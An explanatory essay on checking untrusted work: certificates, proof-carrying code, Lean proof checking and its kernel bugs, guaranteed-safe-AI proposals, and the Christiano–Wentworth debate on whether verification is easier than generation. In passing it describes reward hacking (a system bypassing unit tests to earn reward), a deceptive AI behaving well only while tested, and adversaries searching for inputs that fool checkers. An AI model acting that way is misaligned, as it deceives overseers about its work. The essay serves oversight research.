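# Self-verifying proposals and ex post verification: designing tasks where bad outcomes can be shown to be bad

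## What does it mean to check a proposal by its content or by trying it?

People often have to decide whether to use a plan, a design or a piece of research whose maker they cannot fully trust. They can examine the work itself, or they can try it out and look at the results. If someone claims that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97, anyone can confirm it by doing the multiplication, whether or not they trust the person who made the claim. But however carefully an engineer studies the design for a new solar cell, someone eventually has to build the cell, put it in the light and measure its output.

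A *proposal* is any plan, design, proof, program or piece of research that someone offers for use. The *checker* is the person, program or procedure that decides whether to use it, and the *specification* is the written statement of what the proposal must achieve. A *self-verifying proposal* is one whose content lets the checker establish that it is good, regardless of who made it. *Ex post verification* means carrying out a proposal, in full or in a limited trial, and judging it by the results. These ideas developed separately in computer science, in the economics of markets where sellers know more than buyers, and in writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

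Even checking a multiplication depends on the specification. If the specification asks for two whole numbers whose product is 8,051, the trivial answer of 1 and 8,051 passes. If it asks for two numbers greater than 1, a single multiplication shows that 83 and 97 pass. If it asks for prime factors, the checker must also confirm that 83 and 97 are prime. They are, because neither is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and every composite number below 121 is divisible by at least one of those. For harder problems, the maker can sometimes supply a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer easy to check, or a formal proof that a computer can check line by line.

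The specification for the solar cell might be an efficiency of 20 per cent. A tester shines a known power of light, say 10 watts, on the cell and measures the electrical power it delivers. The cell meets the specification if it delivers at least 2 watts. This shows how the cell performs on the day of the test, but it is much weaker evidence of how the cell will perform after twenty years on a roof.

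### Examining the work or examining its maker

Multiplying the factors and measuring the cell both examine the thing produced. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this output-focused verification. The alternative is process-focused verification, in which confidence comes from examining whatever produced the output. For Carlsmith, someone has verified that an output has a property when they are justifiably confident that it does, with or without a proof.

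Testing how well a solar cell converts sunlight gives an output-focused reason to believe the cell works. The company's record of making good cells gives a process-focused reason, as does the expectation that customers would sue the company if it lied. Process-focused reasons need not involve taking anyone's word. An engineer who argues that a cell should work because of how it was built and the physical principles it relies on is also reasoning mainly from the process.

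Auditors are harder to classify. On Carlsmith's account, an independent auditing firm's verdict counts as output-focused evidence about the solar cell, even though the customer trusts the firm because of its methods and reputation. The verdict of an auditor that the solar company funds and staffs does not count, or at least does not justify any confidence. The test is whether the auditor's trustworthiness depends on the maker's. This test also explains why a checker may use a calculator to multiply two long factors. The checker trusts the calculator, but the person who supplied the factors cannot influence it.

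Pure cases of output-focused verification are rare. Carlsmith's candidate is factoring a semiprime, a number with exactly two prime factors. Within reasonable limits on the size of the numbers, even a wildly intelligent adversary cannot convince a checker that two factors multiply to the semiprime when they don't. (Carlsmith sets aside whether the factors are prime.) Tests on a solar cell are less secure. They work well on cells from ordinary manufacturers, but a sufficiently capable adversary might build a cell that passes every test and still does not work. A customer who relies on the tests is therefore also relying, usually without noticing, on an ordinary company having made the cell.

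Most evaluation mixes the two. Carlsmith's later essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* uses the example of a string theory textbook by a group of professors. A physicist checking its accuracy can work through some of the derivations, and will also consider who the professors are. Carlsmith thinks much of the alignment problem arises because AI disrupts this mix. As AI systems become able to deceive their users, tamper with measurements or work in fields that nobody can follow, checking the work oneself becomes a weaker reason to trust it, and people have to rely more on knowledge of the process or on an independent judge.

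Machine learning uses a similar pair of terms for a different distinction. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, separates systems whose developers supervise each step of the reasoning from those whose developers supervise only the final result. This distinction concerns how a system is built, while Carlsmith's concerns the reasons for believing that a piece of work is good.

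### The two errors of a checker

A checker makes a false acceptance when it accepts a bad proposal and a false rejection when it rejects a good one. For example, a set of tests that passes a faulty program makes a false acceptance, and a grading program that marks "0.5" as wrong because the answer key has "1/2" makes a false rejection. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad proposals that pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of good proposals that fail. A checker that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero, but it is useless because it also rejects every good proposal.

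Measurement laboratories face both errors when they check items against legal limits. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), considers cases such as the concentration of mercury in industrial waste water. The true concentration is either within the permitted range or outside it, but the laboratory has only a measurement, which may be off. The guide uses the term consumer's risk for the risk of accepting an item that breaks the limit, and producer's risk for the risk of rejecting one that meets it. A laboratory can reduce one risk by increasing the other. Suppose the limit is 10 units and readings are usually within 1 unit of the truth. If the laboratory passes only samples that read below 9, few illegal samples will get through, but more legal ones will fail.

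A process designed to expose bad work is mainly a defence against false acceptance, partly because false rejections are more likely to be challenged. The maker of a good proposal knows what is in it and has good reason to contest a rejection, revise the work or submit it again. Those who gain from a false acceptance have no reason to report it, and the bad proposal goes into use.

Even if a checker rarely accepts a bad proposal, a maker who keeps submitting them can have a high chance of success. If the checker passes 1 per cent of bad proposals and its errors are independent, a maker who submits 100 different bad proposals has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

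How sure the checker needs to be also depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is bad, *L* the loss from using a bad one and *G* the gain from using a good one. Using the proposal is worthwhile on average only if *pL* is less than (1 − *p*)*G*. When the possible loss is 99 times the possible gain, the checker needs to get *p* below 1 per cent. When the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, as when a good proposal would end an epidemic and a bad one would waste an afternoon, the checker should worry more about rejecting a good proposal than about accepting a bad one.

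### When a fault can be shown in time

A bad proposal is *demonstrably bad* when the checker can obtain evidence of the fault in time to act on it. Some bad proposals don't meet this condition, because nobody can establish the fault or because people establish it only after the damage is done.

Wrong factors of 8,051 meet all of these conditions before anyone uses them. A solar cell whose seal will fail in its fifteenth year may contain no evidence of the fault on the day it is tested. After an unnecessary car repair, the sound part that the mechanic removed is evidence, but the customer will never see it if the garage throws it away. A bridge that collapses under its first full load provides strong evidence that the design was bad, but too late to protect the people on it.

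The *detection lag* is the time between a failure and someone noticing it. A fault is correctable only if the detection lag plus the response time is shorter than the time until the harm becomes permanent. Carlsmith relies on a condition of this kind in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* when he separates AI systems that merely do a task badly from systems that seize power. He treats the first problem as one that people can learn from and correct, provided they notice it reasonably soon and can still retrain the system. An unrecoverable catastrophe allows no such learning, so anyone who wants to rule one out has to do so beforehand, and some of the confidence has to come from knowledge of the process.

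### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists drew a similar distinction based on when a buyer can judge what a seller offers. In *Advertising as Information* (1974), Phillip Nelson restated a distinction from his 1970 paper. Buyers can determine *search qualities*, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before they pay, but they can determine *experience qualities*, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only after they buy. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added *credence qualities*, which are expensive to judge even after purchase.

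Search qualities correspond to checking by content, and experience qualities to ex post verification. The parallel is useful because Nelson worked out how each kind of check affects the seller's honesty. A shop gains little by misdescribing a dress's style, since customers will see the dress before they pay. It can profit from exaggeration only up to the cost of the customers' journey, because someone who has already travelled may settle for slightly less than the advertisement promised. A tuna buyer's main power is to refuse to buy the brand again, which disciplines a seller who depends on repeat custom but not one who needs only one sale. By extension, it does nothing about a proposal that people can carry out only once.

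Credence goods are goods whose quality buyers cannot establish by inspecting or using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, note that economists use the term in two ways. In one usage, buyers can tell how well off they are afterwards but not whether they received what they needed. Medical treatment, repairs and software are standard examples. In the other, buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with organic food, low-emission electricity or tuna from boats that spare dolphins. A buyer can judge the tuna's taste by eating it, but whether dolphins were spared depends on how it was caught. Examining the fish cannot reveal that, so someone has to inspect the boats.

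The car repair shows that a successful trial can leave much unverified. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a customer who can observe whether the fault is gone. If the engine still rattles, the customer knows the repair was insufficient. If the engine runs smoothly, the mechanic may have made the right repair, replaced far more than necessary, or charged for work without doing it, and the car drives the same in each case. If the customer asks the mechanic to put the old part in the boot, the mechanic must at least replace something, and a customer who knows enough to examine the part can see whether it was defective.

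That last condition matters a lot. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The gap is what one would expect if surgeons took advantage of patients' ignorance, though it does not prove that they do. Letting buyers see what they received may not be enough, because they still do not know what their problem required. Dulleck and colleagues ran a market experiment with 936 participants, in which theory predicted that either of two rules would make trade efficient. Requiring sellers to provide sufficient quality had a large effect, but letting buyers verify which quality they had received had a minor effect at best.

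### Checks that train the maker

In AI development, the checker's verdicts can also change the maker. Developers train many AI systems by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly, a checker gives each attempt a score called a reward, and a training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the form now common for language models, in which a program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. If a model gives four answers to a question and the checker accepts one, the average reward is 0.25. The accepted answer is 0.75 above the average and the other three are 0.25 below it, so the procedure makes the accepted answer more likely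 and the others less likely.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the accepted answer was right, so a false acceptance strengthens the behaviour that produced it just as a correct one does. The result can be *reward hacking*, in which an AI system scores well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that was asked to write working code but instead bypasses the unit tests, which are automatic checks on parts of the code. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone, if the shortcut earned a reward and training made it more frequent.

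For this reason, a checker's overall error rate is a poor predictor of the harm its errors will do. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger may halt its progress or ruin its performance. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with two checkers that accepted some wrong numerical answers. One accepted answers within a certain distance of the truth on either side, and the other accepted answers within the same distance on only one side. The second checker made fewer false acceptances at the start, but training with it went worse, apparently because it steadily pushed the model towards errors in one direction.

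When the errors are random, false acceptance less clearly deserves special attention. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs with many combinations of the two error rates, and the results do not show that avoiding one error is generally better than avoiding the other. The case for guarding first against false acceptance is strongest when the maker can discover what the checker wrongly accepts and produce more of it.

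## When can a proposal carry its own proof?

A proposal can carry its own proof when its specification is exact and its maker can add a certificate that the checker knows how to test. Many programs return only an answer, such as "yes" or a single number, so a user cannot tell a correct answer from the result of a bug. Testing the program beforehand may not be enough. *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, gives the example of LEDA, a software library with a program that decides whether a network can be drawn flat without any lines crossing. That program contained an error that was discovered only after years of intensive use.

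*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) recommends certifying algorithms, which take an input *x* and return both an answer *y* and a certificate *w*. A separate checking program accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is the correct answer for *x*. The user can rely on an accepted answer without trusting the original program, the programmer or the method. The checker is usually much simpler than the program it checks, so it is easier to get right.

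### A colouring or an odd cycle

Suppose a manager wants to divide five employees, A to E, between an early and a late shift. Four pairs refuse to work together: A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and E. We can draw this as a graph, with a point for each employee and a line, called an edge, joining each of these pairs. Assigning the shifts then means giving each point one of two colours so that every edge joins points of different colours.

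A certifying program reports that the division is possible and supplies one, in which A, C and E work early and B and D work late. The checker confirms that each of the four quarrels is between an early worker and a late one.

Now suppose A and E also refuse to work together. The program puts A on the early shift, which forces B and E onto the late shift and then C and D onto the early shift. But C and D refuse to work together. Tracing the forced choices back from C and from D to A gives the loop A–B–C–D–E–A, which has five edges. The program reports that no division exists and supplies this loop, an *odd cycle*, as its certificate. Anyone can confirm that each of the five pairs refuses to work together and that the shifts would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible with an odd number of edges.

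The checker only needs to understand why an odd cycle rules out a two-colouring. The program can always find a certificate because every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, but the checker doesn't need to know why that theorem is true.

A failed certificate does not prove the opposite answer. If the program reports that the division is possible but supplies one that puts two enemies on the same shift, the checker rejects it. The answer may still be right, because a different division might work. To prove the answer wrong, someone has to produce an odd cycle.

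Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no problems by which answers have short certificates. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a checker can test in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. It is in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. Two-colouring, for example, is in both classes.

With three shifts, a valid division still proves a "yes", so three-colouring is in NP. But nobody knows a kind of certificate for "no" that stays short for every graph. If one existed, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt. A consultant who offers the manager a three-shift rota can therefore prove that it works, but one who reports that no such rota exists and the firm must hire more staff may have no short proof. Even a certificate that is easy to check can be very hard to find, though people disagree about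 how far this holds outside mathematics.

McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They prove that any deterministic program can be made certifying, in a weak sense, without becoming much slower, if there is a formal proof that the program is correct. They call the construction artificial, and finding a natural certificate for a new problem still takes ingenuity.

### Code that arrives with a safety proof

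A certificate for one answer is not enough for someone who wants to run a stranger's program again and again on new inputs. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, devised *proof-carrying code* for an operating system that has to decide whether to run a program from an untrusted source. Suppose the program inspects packets of data arriving from a network. The method works as follows:

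1. The operating system publishes a safety policy. For example, the program may read the bytes of the current packet but no other memory.
2. The program's author works out what must be true for every instruction to obey the policy. If an instruction reads byte *i* of a packet that is *n* bytes long, counting from zero, then 0 ≤ *i* < *n* must hold whenever the program reaches that instruction.
3. The author proves these conditions and ships the proof with the program.
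4. The operating system derives the conditions again from the code it received, and checks that the proof establishes them.
5. If the proof passes, the program runs at full speed, with no further safety checks.

Because the operating system derives the conditions itself, an author cannot get a dangerous program accepted by attaching a valid proof about a harmless one. Nor can someone get a dangerous program accepted by altering the code in transit, because no valid proof exists for code that breaks the policy.

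The operating system needs to trust only the policy, the procedure that derives the conditions and the small program that checks the proof, not the author or the tools that produced the code. But the proof shows only that the code follows the policy, so a program that was supposed to pick out suspicious packets but ignores all of them can still have a valid safety proof.

### AI models that prove their answers

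A trained AI model poses a harder problem, because nobody has a proof that the model as a whole is correct. Developers usually report its average accuracy, but a user who knows that a model is right 99 per cent of the time still can't tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, 2024) proposes training models to convince a checking algorithm that each answer is correct. For most inputs, a *Self-Proving model* gives the correct answer and also convinces the checker. The checker must be *sound*, meaning that no model can convince it of a wrong answer on any input, except with some small probability. Soundness depends only on the checker, so it holds however the model was trained and whatever its goals. The proof can be a single certificate or an exchange in which the checker queries the model, and some related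 systems add a second party that attacks the answer.

Their demonstration used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. The certificate is a pair of whole numbers, −1 and 3, for which 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The checker confirms that this sum is correct and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A model that answers 3 cannot produce a certificate, because every sum of this form is a multiple of 6.

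Amit and colleagues used two training methods, imitation of exchanges that the checker had accepted and reinforcement learning with the checker's acceptance as the reward. With a sound checker, reinforcement learning almost never rewards a wrong answer. A poorly trained model will fail to prove many of its answers, but the user will know which ones. The approach requires a problem with a mathematically defined right answer and a sound checker for it, which excludes most questions people ask AI models.

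### How Lean checks a proof

Exact specifications are most plentiful in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Every expression in Lean has a type. The expression 3 has the type "natural number", and a proof of a statement is an expression whose type is that statement. Checking a proof therefore means confirming that its type is the statement to be proved.

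A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, checks proofs. Users rarely write complete proofs by hand. They call automated procedures that search for the missing steps, and Lean translates the result into a minimal language that the kernel can process. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that Lean isolates a small kernel to make the system more trustworthy. If a bug in a search procedure produces a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it. Users can therefore use any tool to find a proof, including an AI system they don't trust.

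AI systems used Lean for several major results in late 2026. In September, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" by reaching infinite speeds. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians rushed to check the proof with a program Breitner had just created.

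When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's rules, the definitions in the code and any axioms the proof uses. A reader can have Lean list those axioms. The list should contain only three standard ones, because an author can add others or use the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing proof.

### Whether the formal statement means what people intended

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, states that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the intended statement. Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. An easy way to write this in Lean uses natural numbers instead, which in Lean include 0. The formal statement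 is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A mistake that makes a formal statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it impossible to prove, which people would soon notice. For example, suppose a theorem is about all objects with a certain property, but an error in the definition means that no object has it. The theorem is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a valid proof that has nothing to do with the original question.

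Sometimes the Lean code proves less than the paper does. Xena reports that, of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main statement in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

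Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The final statement is short, but it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI systems wrote. Xena reported no known claims, as of 12 November 2026, that anyone had carefully checked the most intricate definitions. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them, since an error in such a precise list would probably have made the theorem false. This is good evidence for a classification, but much weaker evidence for a statement that a mistake could make easier to prove.

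The Lean Language Reference recommends treating AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as if they came from someone trying to mislead the user. Lean code can change how Lean interprets a statement or attack the computer that checks it. The manual recommends a tool called comparator for these proofs. A person writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator processes the submitted proof in isolation, passes it to Lean's kernel and confirms that it proves exactly the statement in the trusted file. This prevents whoever made the proof from changing the statement, but it can't correct a mistake the person made when writing the trusted file.

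### Errors in the checker

A proof checker is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, which made it possible to prove any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

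Lean users can guard against such bugs by running a proof through a second kernel written by other people. In this case, a week-old version of nanoda, the main alternative, also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares such double-checking to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. But two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. A second kernel is therefore worth having, though a maker who searches both for weaknesses may find a pair that lets the same false proof through.

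Breitner's new checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision. Users don't have to trust Claude, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof, but they do have to assume that standard set theory is consistent and that the software that turns con-leche into a running program works correctly. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a translation of con-leche into another programming language, which makes it very unlikely that the same software fault would affect both versions.

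These precautions guard against a danger that is so far mostly hypothetical. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. For a result that many people examine, a misread statement is probably a bigger risk than a bug in Lean's kernel.

### A checked theorem and an understood one

A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. An AI system translating a written proof into Lean only has to produce a proof that Lean accepts, so it can repair or replace steps. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but the Lean check then gives readers no assurance about the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical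 prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a faithful translation of a particular paper.

Many mathematicians care more about the argument in a proof than about knowing that the result is true. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians spent years simplifying until students could learn them. If AI companies produce solutions quickly and in bulk, people may learn that many statements are true without gaining those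 ideas.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, although its original proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. He may be right, but a Lean check does not require anyone to interpret the proof, so this depends on mathematicians choosing to do the extra work.

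In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems that Lean has checked, but he calls this belief basically an appeal to authority and says he does not know that a result is true until he has studied it. Lean is an authority, but it passes Carlsmith's test for auditors because it is independent of whoever produced the proof. That is enough for someone who only needs to use the theorem, but not for someone who wants to know why it holds.

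### Proofs about the physical world

A mathematical proof can show that a program never reads forbidden memory. To prove that a household robot will never injure anyone, someone must first describe homes, people and injuries in mathematical terms. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose doing this for AI systems. Their approach has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
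- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which supplies a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not

They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in powerful systems. Testers may miss a rare failure, and a deceptive system might recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

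For a self-driving car, the specification could be a ranked set of driving rules. The world model would cover the car's other parts, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers. While the car is driving, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still hold and hand control to a simpler backup system if they do not.

A proof is only as good as its world model and specification, which are themselves unproved, and the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If there is reason to believe that the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof of safety over *n* steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system will be safe in reality. Long proofs therefore need a very small ε. If ε is 0.001, a proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees only 37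 per cent confidence. Reaching 99 per cent over the same number of steps requires an ε of about 0.00001, and that number has to come from observation or judgement because the proof cannot supply it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system would be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that such a system could exist only in a world predictable enough to model. This makes it plausible that good models are possible, but it doesn't show that people could inspect them. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both accurate and understandable. They suggest that the model could instead allow for a wide range of human actions, with the verifier proving safety for all of them. However, fewer useful systems will pass as that range widens.

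The most general defense of proofs based on a world model is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage over testing, which relies on the assumption that future conditions will resemble the test. Engineers can examine and dispute an assumption once it is written down. But a written assumption can still be false, and a formal proof may lead people to trust it more than they should.

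The specification is a separate difficulty, because nobody has a formal definition of "harm" that works in every situation, and a simpler substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system starts optimising for it. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI could help by finding cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. They recommend starting with narrow tasks, such as building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Biologists can review a list of forbidden sequences much more easily than a definition of harm. Even then, a proof about the machine's software may not be enough, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. The paper discusses extending the proofs to the chips and sensors,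 with the laws of physics as the starting assumptions.

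## Is checking a proposal easier than producing one?

Few proposals can come with a formal proof, because few have an exact specification. A company that hires a contractor or takes advice from an AI system usually has to judge the work by reading it, asking questions and trying it out. Many people expect this to go well because checking work seems to take less effort than producing it. Wei's example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is quick for anyone to check.

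If checking a proposal is generally easier than producing one, people can delegate work they could not do themselves and only check the results. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, has long defended a version of this claim. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks it fails in most of the cases that matter. They argued about it in online comment threads in 2022, and Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024.

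### Writing a program that halts

Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, traces the belief that checking is easier than producing to problems in NP. Most complexity theorists think some of these problems are far harder to solve than to check, but NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. On Wentworth's reading, the belief therefore amounts to saying that checking is easier than producing wherever checking is easy.

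His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But no procedure can check, for every program someone might propose, whether it halts.

The proof goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Someone could then write another program, D, which reads the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program halts when it receives its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D halts. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so an H that is always right cannot exist.

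Some commenters objected that the example changes what "producing" means. A Sudoku solver has to solve a puzzle set by someone else, whereas someone writing a halting program can choose any program they like. The checker has to handle every possible program. For a fixed yes-or-no question, checking an answer can never be harder than finding it, because the checker can ignore whatever was submitted and work out the answer alone.

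Even so, the situation in Wentworth's example is common. One commenter gave the example of semiprimes, which are products of two primes. Anyone can make a large one by multiplying two primes, but someone who receives only the product will struggle to confirm that it is one. The maker can remove this difficulty by supplying the two primes as a certificate. Software review has the same imbalance, because a programmer can stick to techniques they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever someone else chose to write.

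### Sending unclear cases back

Christiano replied that a checker does not have to decide every case. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile qualifies. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means, but the checker can ask for a taller pile instead.

The same answer works for programs. A checker who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. To decide whether it halts, the checker would have to settle whether those axioms are consistent. The checker can instead reject it and ask for a program that obviously halts. A checker who accepts only programs with no loops and no parts that call themselves will reject many good programs, but will never accept one that runs forever.

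Websites use this strategy. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that most sites do not let users submit HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to tell whether a piece of HTML is harmless. They instead accept a simpler notation such as Markdown, which gives a malicious user far fewer ways to do harm.

Wentworth answered that the checker has to know which cases are unclear. An adversary searches for cases that fool the checker, such as a program that seems obviously to halt but does not, and the checker will see no reason to send it back. Wentworth therefore thinks that writing secure software takes less effort than confirming that someone else's code has no holes. The reviewer has to rule out weaknesses everywhere in the code, because a single one is enough for an attacker.

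He also argued that everyday examples of easy checking depend on low standards. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, he said, only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If missing an error carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if making an error carried the same penalty, and that people need only a meaningful chance of catching fraud to delegate work to AI.

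A meaningful chance of detecting a fault is enough when the maker has something to lose, or when there will be many more pieces of work and each detected fault leads to a correction. It is not enough when one undetected fault could do irreversible harm. Much of the disagreement arises because Christiano has the first situation in mind and Wentworth has the second.

### Faults that someone else points out

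Christiano also argued that the checker does not have to find the fault alone. It is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one, and AI systems could do the searching. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, makes the same argument in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If a language model writes an entire code base, people will miss many of the bugs, but they can much more easily judge whether a bug that a second model points out is real.

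The history of the four colour theorem supports this and also shows its limits. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years because it looked the same as a correct proof. Then Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method failed, and anyone who followed the argument could see the error.

One commenter raised this difficulty with Christiano. An AI system can keep reporting problems for people to fix, but at some point someone has to believe that no serious problem is left. Nobody can confirm that by looking at a single place in the code. If the system doing the searching is untrustworthy, its failure to report more problems is weak evidence that none remain.

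Wentworth doubted that a lack of known counterexamples should reassure anyone, since people don't notice the faults that fool them. He cited juries, whose unreliability suggests to him that ordinary people often miss a flaw even after a lawyer points it out. Juries are weak evidence for this, because bad verdicts may also come from jurors misunderstanding the legal standard or choosing to ignore it.

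Christiano proposed studying this question by looking for faults that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, and seeing how common each kind is. In software, someone who claims to have found a weakness can prove it by carrying out the attack. Christiano had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, whose participants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone had pointed it out. This is good evidence about short programs with a single trick, but weaker evidence about faults that arise from the interaction of many parts of a large system.

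### "Easier" does not mean "easy"

Checking a proposal can be easier than producing one and still be too hard. If a design takes ten years to produce and one year to check, a buyer with only an afternoon to spare still cannot check it. Commenters said Wentworth was arguing against the claim that checking is easy, when his opponents had claimed only that it is easier than producing.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) considers household items such as his keyboard, water bottle and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any of them in depth, he would usually find flaws that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers do not notice. In a comment, he adds that he could not write down a test of which refrigerator is best for him by his own long-term values. Even if an AI system gave him a mathematical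 proof that one refrigerator was best, he could not tell whether the proof rested on the right assumptions about what he values.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that he did not much care whether his refrigerator had hidden faults, unless it would be easier to build a better one than to notice them. Almost no buyers could build a refrigerator themselves, but they can all tell whether it keeps milk cold. Other commenters made the same observation about chairs and pepper grinders. Buyers are therefore far better off delegating to the manufacturer than doing without, even if the product is worse than it could be.

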